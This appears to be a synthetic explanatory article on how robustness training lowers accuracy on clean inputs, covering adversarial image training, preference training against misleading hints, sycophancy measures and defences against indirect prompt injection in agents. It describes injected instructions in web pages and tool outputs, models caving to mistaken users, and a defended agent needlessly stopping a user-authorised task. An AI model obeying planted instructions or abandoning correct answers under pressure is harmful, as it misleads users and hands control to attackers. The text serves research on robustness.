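# The cost on clean inputs of training models to distrust their inputs

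## Distrust training and how its cost is measured

Distrust training is training meant to keep a machine-learning model's answers right when its input is wrong, misleading or hostile. Developers apply it to image classifiers, chat assistants, systems that answer from searched documents, and software agents, because all of these take in material that nobody has checked. The training often makes the model do worse on clean inputs, which contain nothing misleading, and the size of that drop is the clean cost.

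In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a plausible false hint had led Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model from Meta, to a wrong answer, and trained it to prefer a correct response. On MIST, their benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model's accuracy with a false hint rose from 54.4% to 63.3%. Before the training, a true hint had raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 78.5%. Afterwards, a true hint lowered it from 70.9% to 56.4%, so the model would have done better to ignore the hint. Apparently the training had taught it to avoid whatever answer the context offered.

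### Four kinds of untrusted input

The oldest work concerns perturbed images. An attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, chosen so that the classifier mislabels the object. Researchers limit the change in advance, commonly to at most 8 steps per color value on a scale from 0 to 255.

Chat models can drop a correct answer when a user states a false belief or just asks "Are you sure?" In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use the name factual sycophancy for a model's movement toward a user's mistaken and unsupported belief. They treat it as a failure of in-context updating, which is a model's revision of its answer in light of information in the prompt. Such revision is often desirable, because the prompt may contain a valid correction, meaning a true statement, from a user or a document, that contradicts the model's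 wrong answer.

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and put what they find into the prompt. The search can return false or outdated passages along with good ones, and a document seems to carry more authority than a user. When Sun and colleagues worded a false hint as a sentence from a retrieved document, it overturned 25.5% of the answers that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had got right unaided. False hints worded as a user's belief, which were attached to other questions, overturned none.

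Agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, read web pages, emails and tool results. An attacker can plant an instruction in that material, and the agent may carry it out because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one stream of language. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Agents can't avoid the problem by refusing every instruction in a tool output, because some are part of the task. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that asks for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox, which the agent must provide to finish the job.

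### How the training works

Adversarial training, the usual method for images, makes the attack part of the lesson. At each step an algorithm searches for the permitted change that most increases the classifier's error on a training image, and then adjusts the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

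$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error and $\Delta$ the set of permitted changes. Without the inner maximum this is ordinary training. Developers can also mix altered and unaltered images, and the mix matters. In the experiments of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), with 32 images per training step, a larger number of altered images raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on clean pictures. Going past half brought no significant further gain under attack and cost up to one more point on the clean ones.

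Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a developer-supplied target answer, such as a correct solution to a question that comes with a false hint. Preference optimization raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model. Sun and colleagues used DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, with the misled answer as the rejected one.

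Self-distillation also needs a frozen copy of the model, but uses it to supply the training targets. The copy reads the harmless version of a prompt, and the trainable model learns to match the copy's output probabilities token by token. In the version that Dhouib and colleagues use against planted instructions, the trainable model sees either the harmless prompt or the same prompt with an attack inside, and the target is the same in both cases.

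### Three kinds of clean input

One MIST question is about the fuel cost of driving to a town 200 km away and back in a car that uses 6 liters per 100 km, with fuel at 2 dollars a liter. The answer is 48 dollars. A clean version of this question can have no added context, correct context or irrelevant context, and which one a test uses determines what it can detect. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B on all 1,000 questions, before and after training only on misleading examples.

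| Added to the question | In the fuel example | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (question alone) | 69.5% | 70.9% |
| Misleading context | the official key gives 24 | 54.4% | 63.3% |
| Correct context | the official key gives 48 | 78.5% | 56.4% |
| Irrelevant context | the solutions leave this entry blank | 69.3% | 70.6% |

A developer who tested only with plain and misleading prompts would see just the top two rows and conclude that the training had worked without any downside.

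A test with only plain and misleading prompts can favor a model that ignores all context. If a filter deleted everything except the question before the untrained Llama read it, the model would score 69.5% in every row. That is a gain of 15 points on misleading prompts, more than the actual training achieved, with no loss on plain prompts. The filter produces blanket resistance, meaning that all context is discounted, whether true or false. On this two-condition test, it beats a model with selective trust, which rejects misleading context and still uses correct context, unless that model is perfect. Only the correct-context row reveals the problem, because the model loses the 9 points that true hints used to add.

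### Measures of cost and of resistance

Image researchers report standard accuracy, the share of unmodified images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly when an attacker alters each image in the worst permitted way. In practice, they estimate robust accuracy with a fixed set of strong attacks, so a better attack could still lower the figure. The clean cost is the drop in standard accuracy from a baseline, which papers on robust classifiers rarely provide.

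Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied baselines from ordinary classifiers for 186 adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the models trained against the 8-step attack scored on average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture. Across four test settings, the average architecture-matched gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. The matched gap is the better estimate of the training's effect, because the larger gap also reflects the use of weaker architectures. It is still an estimate, since Bunzel took the baseline from a related architecture for about half the models. Language-model researchers can make this comparison more easily because they can usually test the same model before and after training.

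For questions with added context, the correct-to-wrong rate isolates the damage that a misleading hint does:

$$\frac{\text{questions right without context but wrong with misleading context}}{\text{questions right without context}}$$

The calculation excludes questions that the model could not answer anyway. In the Llama experiment the rate fell from 31.5% to 23.3%, so the result would have counted as a success by this measure too.

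Tests of how well a model resists mistaken users should count answer changes in both directions. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged models with a bare "Are you sure?" and recorded a cave rate (how often right answers turned wrong) and a correction rate (how often wrong answers turned right). Both rates were zero when OLMo-2 7B, an open model, had to answer the challenge immediately, without reasoning. If only the cave rate were reported, the model would seem perfectly firm, even though it also failed to correct any of its wrong answers.

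*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the same two flips regressive and progressive sycophancy, and its test prompts support even the correct answers with fabricated citations. A model that reaches the right answer by believing an invented paper improves only its score. Shapira and colleagues would judge the revision by the support available when the model made it, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy does not measure that support, which is a reason to treat correction rates with some care.

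For agents, benign utility is the share of tasks completed when no attack is present, and utility under attack is the share completed when one is. The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker's goal is achieved. An agent that stops using its tools will have a very low attack success rate but be useless. Dhouib and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a user authorizes a password change and tells the agent to finish the job without further help. The original model fetches the verification code through its tools and completes the change, while the defended model stops and asks the user for the code.

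Output drift is the change in a model's output probabilities on harmless inputs, relative to the model before training. Dhouib and colleagues compute it by running both models over the same answers and comparing their probabilities at each token. Drift can show changes in behavior that accuracy scores miss, though those changes may not make the model worse.

### The break-even share

Whether a clean cost is worth paying depends on how often misleading input turns up. Suppose that training gains $G$ percentage points of accuracy on misleading inputs and loses $C$ points on clean ones, and that a share $m$ of all inputs is misleading. The overall change in accuracy is

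$$mG - (1-m)C$$

which is positive exactly when

$$m > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even share. In an invented example with $G = 16$ and $C = 4$, it is 4/20, or 20%. If 50 of every 1,000 inputs are misleading, the training corrects 8 answers and spoils 38. If 300 are misleading, it corrects 48 and spoils 28.

$C$ is an average over the kinds of clean input, so it depends on their mix. In the Llama results, if the clean prompts never carry correct context, the training does no harm on them and is worthwhile at any share. If they divide equally among the three kinds, $C$ is about 6.5 points and the break-even share is about 42%. If every clean prompt carries a true hint, the break-even share rises to 71%.

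In real use, the share of questions that rest on false assumptions is probably a good deal lower than that. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labeled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that about 13% rested on a false assumption. At that share, a method that loses one point on sound questions must gain 6.7 points on faulty ones to break even. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this share, answering the question directly beat all the methods that first look for false assumptions. Most of those methods rely on prompting rather than training, but the same break-even calculation applies to both. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and Wang and colleagues expect higher shares in fields such as medicine, where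 lay users know less.

Lee derives a parallel rule for pushback, under which challenging a model raises its accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below $c/(c+k)$. Here $c$, the correction rate, is the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged, and $k$, the cave rate, is the share of right answers it abandons. On one set of exam questions, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so the threshold was 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points.

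The break-even formula has no term for harm, so it counts a hijacked agent and a wrong quiz answer as one error each. This makes it nearly useless for planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found such instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 8 in a million. That is a lower bound, since they searched for known phrasings, but if only accuracy mattered, a share anywhere near it could not justify any measurable loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A similar scan by Google found commands to delete every file on the user's machine, a few attempts at data theft and many pranks.

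If a successful attack does $h$ times the harm of an ordinary error, the threshold drops to $C/(C+hG)$. With the invented numbers above and $h = 100$, it falls from 20% to 0.25%. For the threshold to fall to 8 in a million, $h$ would have to be about 31,000. Still, a web-wide average is a poor guide to what one agent will encounter, because attackers can choose which inbox or page to target. The value of $m$ can also change. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits, so if many agents were easy to hijack, attacks would presumably increase.

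None of these measures shows where a clean cost comes from. Tsipras and colleagues argue that in some tasks high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy are incompatible even with unlimited data, and even an ideal reasoner would have to discount a true hint that looks exactly like a false one. No improvement in training would remove such costs. But the DPO recipe that lowered Llama-3.2-3B's correct-context accuracy by 22 points lowered Qwen3-4B's by less than 3. The test questions were identical, so the difference must come from the models or the training examples drawn from them. The question for each of the four kinds of untrusted input is therefore which costs would remain under ideal training, and which come from the data, the training objective or the size of the model.

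## Predictive but fragile features: the argument that the cost is inherent

For images, the best-known argument that some loss of accuracy on clean inputs would remain even with ideal training uses an artificial example by Tsipras and colleagues. In the example, most of the evidence for the right label comes from many weak signals, all of which an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. A classifier that uses these signals is nearly perfect on clean inputs but fails under attack. Ignoring them protects the classifier from the attack but leads to more mistakes on clean inputs.

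### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier has to infer it from $d+1$ numbers, called features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on $\eta$ when the label is +1 and on $-\eta$ when it is −1, where $\eta$ is small. As an illustration, suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. Each weak feature then has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

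Averaging all 10,000 features mostly cancels their random parts. The average is still centered on 0.03 or −0.03, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01. Its center is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. In general, averaging gives a standard accuracy above 99% whenever $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, a tiny shift compared with the feature's random variation. This moves the feature's center from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were −1. The average now gives the wrong label as often as it used to give the right one, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

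The strong feature is always −1 or +1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without an attack. It is robust, but its standard accuracy is roughly 5 points lower than it would be if it also used the weak features.

### The bound

Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of evidence and avoid the loss. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. In this example, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

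$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs ($\delta = 0.01$) can be at most 19% accurate under attack. If its clean accuracy is 96%, the cap rises to 76%, and if it is 95%, the cap is also 95%, which the strong feature achieves alone. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the cap on robust accuracy by 19 points.

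The proof comes down to counting disagreements. On clean inputs the weak features, taken together, point to the true label, so they disagree with the strong feature only when the strong feature is wrong. That happens 5% of the time. Under attack the weak features point to the false label, and they disagree with the strong feature whenever it is right, which is 95% of the time. Let $s$ be the share of disagreements in which the classifier follows the strong feature, and $u$ the share of agreements in which it outputs the opposite of both. Then

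$$\text{standard error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,s, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)\,u + p\,s.$$

Raising $u$ adds more to the error on clean inputs than to the accuracy under attack, so the best choice is $u = 0$. An error of 1% on clean inputs then requires $0.05s = 0.01$, so $s$ is 0.2 and accuracy under attack is $0.95 \times 0.2$, or 19%.

More data would not help, because a clean input whose strong feature points to the wrong label has exactly the same distribution as an attacked input with the opposite label. Even a classifier that knew all the probabilities would have to choose which of the two cases to get right.

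Tsipras and colleagues also check what training does to a standard type of linear classifier in this example. When $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, ordinary training yields more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal $p$. After the attack, a weak feature points on average to the wrong class, so any weight on it would increase the error. Adversarial training is working as intended here, and the standard accuracy it loses is what the discarded features would have added.

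A similar result holds for a simplified form of the transformer, the network design behind language models, when it learns to classify from labeled examples in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for data drawn from overlapping bell curves, adversarial training leaves the error on clean inputs above the lowest achievable level, even with unlimited data.

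The same pattern shows up with real handwritten digits. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave a robust classifier. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

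### Evidence that photographs contain such features

A photograph has no ready-made list of strong and weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst permitted change:

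$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label, but an attacker can make that correlation negative. In the numerical example above, the attack changes a weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to −0.03, while the strong feature's correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

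Their main experiment tests whether the changes an attacker makes carry real information about the classes. They chose a random target class for each training picture in CIFAR-10 and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as the target. They then relabeled each picture as its target class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

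The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures. It would have had nothing to learn from the new training set if the alterations had been noise that happened to fool one network. In a harsher version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A classifier that relied on visible content would then call real dogs frogs and score close to zero, but this one scored 43.7%. On a nine-class set of animal pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, classifiers trained on the two versions reached 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for normal training.

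These results show that fragile features can predict labels, but not how much they improve accuracy once a classifier already has the robust ones. The accuracy lost on clean inputs depends on that improvement. In the theorem, the improvement is large by design, because the weak features are right precisely where the strong feature fails.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost without fragile features. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier still predicted the label. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave 85.4% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 95.3% for training on the originals, but it raised accuracy under a weak attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. So ordinary training can produce some robustness when the fragile features are gone. The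 adversarially trained classifier itself scored 90.8% on clean pictures, so around half of the 10-point loss probably comes from imperfect rebuilding.

The loss of accuracy can also be broken down picture by picture. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The ordinary version got 76.2% right and the adversarially trained one 70.4%. Only the ordinary version was right on 10.0% of the pictures, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.3%. When the attacks used in training were allowed to be three times as large, those shares were 16.9% and 3.6%, and the gap in accuracy grew from 5.7 to 13.3 points.

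Fragile features thus seem to help more often than they hurt, but they also mislead the network on some unaltered pictures. When the experimenters filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the pictures that only its counterpart had classified correctly before. The ordinary network had misclassified all of these pictures at first, so almost any disturbance would have raised its score somewhat. Two ordinary networks also disagree on some pictures, and such disagreement presumably accounts for part of both shares.

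### Objections to the feature account

Some successful attacks don't use predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabeling experiments but also identified attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to one network. These attacks fail on copies of the network trained from different random starting points, and they usually fail on the original too if the picture is slightly rotated, cropped or recolored. They are most common when the permitted change to the picture is small.

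The argument for an inherent loss of accuracy applies only to the part of a classifier's vulnerability that comes from predictive features. A blind spot gives the classifier no information about the label, so removing it should not require any loss of accuracy. Crawford and colleagues also found that the rebuilt "robust" pictures still contain fragile features. Under the 8-step attack, ordinary training on them gave 2.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 61.6%.

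Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether fragile features are generally useful. They trained networks without labels, for example by teaching them to match two altered copies of a picture, and then measured how well the trained networks could support classification. With this matching method on CIFAR-10, pictures containing mainly robust features gave 79% of the accuracy of the original pictures. Pictures containing mainly fragile features gave 43%, and only 7% on a harder collection. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to training with labels.

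That does not refute the relabeling result, since a shortcut that predicts the labels of new photographs still raises accuracy. But it suggests that what counts as useful depends partly on how the network learns. Another kind of training might reach the same accuracy using less fragile features, and discarding the shortcuts would then lower accuracy only slightly.

### Robust error as a sum of two parts

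Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a training method called TRADES. It starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes.

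Their toy example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$, which is also the largest shift the attacker may make. A classifier that has learned every strip has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can shift any point into a neighboring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse, so both errors are 50%. This example is harsher than ordinary image classification because the shift changes the correct label, whereas slightly altering the pixels in a picture of a dog does not.

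TRADES gives accuracy and stability separate terms in the training goal:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The $\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)$ term penalizes wrong answers on the unmodified image $x$. The other term penalizes the difference between the classifier's output on $x$ and its output on the most disruptive permitted version $x'$, without using the correct label. The developer sets this second term's weight, $1/\lambda$. When the weight is close to zero, the toy problem's solution is close to the perfect strip classifier, and as the weight grows very large, the solution approaches the constant answer.

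Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured the effect of this weight on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The last column below uses the break-even formula to give the share of inputs that would have to be under attack before each row's setting became better than the one above it.

| Weight on stability ($1/\lambda$) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
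| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 27% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 34% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 59% |

Early gains in robustness lower standard accuracy less than later gains of the same size. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off is constant, with a break-even share of 5% throughout, because all the weak features are equally fragile. Photographs probably contain features that vary in fragility, which would produce a curve like this one, though imperfect training could also bend the curve. The trade-off also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the same increase in weight raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

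### The early losses on CIFAR-10

Researchers had seen the loss in practice before the theory appeared. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a wide network scored 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training with the 8-step limit, it scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a strong attack. Tsipras and colleagues used a smaller network, whose standard accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with limits of 2, 4 and 8 steps. Training on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures at the 8-step limit raised standard accuracy to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

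They also varied the amount of training data. With few images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the training set grew, this gain shrank and then became a loss. This fits the theorem, in which the loss persists with unlimited data, although an experiment with finite data can't show what happens in the limit.

Still, some of the early loss was avoidable. On the same type of wide network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the 2017 method. Since both measures improved, the older classifier cannot have reached the point where raising one requires lowering the other. Network size was another factor. In the 2017 experiments, the smallest networks gave the same answer to every picture after strong adversarial training.

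Later robust models did much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which covers models published up to 2024, has 93.6% standard and 75.3% robust accuracy, though it is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier on clean pictures. The figures from 2017 to 2019 are therefore a poor estimate of any inherent loss of accuracy, which could be at most a fraction of what those classifiers lost.

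### What the theorem assumes

The impossibility result depends on the attacker's ability to erase real evidence about the label. In the example, a shift of $2\eta$ reverses what the weak features indicate. If the attacker could shift each feature by at most 0.015, half of $\eta$, the weak features would keep half their signal, and a classifier that averaged 40,000 of them would still be right 99.9% of the time under attack. High standard accuracy and high robust accuracy would then be compatible. With the original limit of 0.06, adding weak features only makes the averaging classifier fail more reliably under attack.

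*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) also shows how much depends on the attack's strength. Its result covers classifiers of any shape, assuming that the evidence changes steadily across the ideal decision boundary. If an attack can change an input by at most $\epsilon$, the best robust boundary lies within a distance proportional to $\epsilon$ of the ideal one, or to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the ideal boundary has corners. But the constant in this guarantee can grow with the number of features, so the result is consistent with examples in which thousands of small shifts together overturn the evidence.

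The theorem also requires that the robust evidence be insufficient for perfect accuracy. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would be perfectly accurate and robust, and discarding the weak ones would not reduce clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one with perfect accuracy and robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyzes a related model and attributes the trade-off entirely to features that are both useful and non-robust.

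People are an obvious counterexample to the claim that the cost is inherent, since they recognize photographs well and small pixel changes do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best classifiers on some benchmarks, possibly because the classifiers use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose it under adversarial training. That loss would reflect the limits of current models, so it would not make the cost inherent. The cost is inherent only if the permitted change destroys evidence that no sturdier feature in the picture can replace, and researchers disagree about whether real photographs meet that condition.

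## Limited data and imperfect training: the argument that the cost is avoidable

Photographs may differ from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. Changing each color value by at most 8 steps normally leaves a dog looking like a dog, so a classifier that relied on what people see should be able to ignore the change without losing accuracy. On this view, adversarially trained networks do worse on clean pictures because they have seen too few examples, or because their training makes poor use of them. This loss of accuracy should then shrink as data and methods improve.

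### How a harmless alteration can raise the error

Extra training examples can make a model less accurate even when all of them are correctly labeled. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this for linear rules in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In their setting, the true rule makes no errors with or without an attack, so any loss of accuracy must come from learning with limited data.

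Their simplest case has three inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rule is $y = 4x_1 + 0x_2 + 4x_3$ and the learner is trained on one example, (0, 0, 1), with the answer 4. Of the many rules that fit, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which has weights (0, 0, 4). Now add an altered version of the example, (1, 1, 0), whose answer is still 4. The rule with the smallest sum of squares that fits both examples has weights (2, 2, 4). The first weight has moved toward its true value of 4, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0.

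The effect on ordinary inputs depends on how much $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary. Suppose they are uncorrelated, with mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The average squared error is $16\lambda_1$ before the alteration and $4\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$ after it. If both mean squares are 1, the error falls from 16 to 8. If $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 10, the error rises from 16 to 44, because the learner now makes a mistake about $x_2$, which varies more.

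In general, the change in error is

$$\text{error before} - \text{error after} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v,$$

where $v$ is the change in the weights, $w$ is the error that remains in them, and $\Sigma$ holds the mean squares and products of the inputs. The $v^\top \Sigma v$ term is the benefit of the extra example and is never negative. The other term can be negative and larger. In the example with $\lambda_2 = 10$, the terms are 44 and −72, so the error rises by 28.

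More data solves the problem. One more correct example, such as (1, 0, 0) with the answer 4, would fix all three weights at their true values, so the altered example could no longer do any harm.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labeled images. They suggest it could vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had found seemingly the opposite trend, with adversarial training helping clean accuracy when there were few images and hurting it when there were many. A proof by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, may reconcile the two results. It shows that, on a simple problem, the gap under weak attacks first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero, but persists under attacks strong enough to change the true answer. The two sets of experiments could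 lie on different parts of such a curve. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to show whether the gap eventually vanishes.

### Robust self-training

Robust self-training uses unlabeled pictures, which are much cheaper than labeled ones, to keep the robust classifier close to the ordinary one. A developer first trains a classifier in the ordinary way on labeled pictures, then uses it to label a large collection of new pictures, without correcting its mistakes. The developer then trains a second classifier on both collections, penalizing wrong answers on unaltered pictures as well as answers that an attack can change.

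Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear rules without noise and with unlimited unlabeled inputs, this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary learner, and that an attack does not increase its error. In the three-input example, the unlabeled inputs would show that $x_2$ varies far more than $x_1$. The method would therefore give weights of about 3.6 and 0.4 instead of 2 and 2, with a squared error of about 1.5, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

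They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide network and 500,000 unlabeled pictures. The robust accuracies are for the 8-step limit.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabeled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial (the 2017 method) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
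| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose by at least 4 points for both methods. For the 2017 method, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 3.4, measured against ordinary training on labeled pictures alone. The loss is 4.6 points against the fairer baseline, which also uses the unlabeled pictures.

Training against other kinds of attack need not lower standard accuracy. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the pictures, training on the worst of ten random alterations raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Rotated pictures probably resemble those the network will be given in use, whereas the pixel changes in an attack do not occur in ordinary photographs.

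### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much extra data robustness can require. In their model, each of two classes has a hidden pattern of $d$ numbers, one the opposite of the other, and every example is its class's pattern plus noise. They set the noise so that one labeled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. To reach 99% when an attacker can shift each number by up to $\varepsilon$, the required number of examples $n$ lies within

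$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower bound, no learning method does appreciably better under attack than guessing. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, for which $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, though real pictures are not noisy copies of one pattern and the figure only suggests the scale.

This result concerns robust accuracy, so it does not by itself explain why clean accuracy falls. But in the problem it describes, the conflict between robust and clean accuracy ends once the learner has enough data, because a classifier that is 99% accurate under attack must be at least that accurate on clean inputs.

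The right kind of model can take the place of extra data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose numbers are all −1 or +1 before the attack. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to −1 or +1 needs just one example, because rounding undoes small changes to the numbers. Images of handwritten digits are nearly like this, since most of their pixels are close to black or white. Adding a rounding step to a digit network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that how much extra data is needed depends on how the data are distributed.

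There is no such shortcut for color photographs. A wide network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fit the whole training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy on new pictures was only 47%.

### The distance between classes

More data or better training can remove the cost only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that one exists for common image collections. They define the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single color value. Suppose that pictures from different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, and that a rule assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible picture. An attacker who moves a picture by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the rule still gives the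 right answer.

They then measured the distances in four collections, with color values running from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual attack limit | Required distance (twice the limit) | Smallest distance, training pictures | Smallest distance, test to training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
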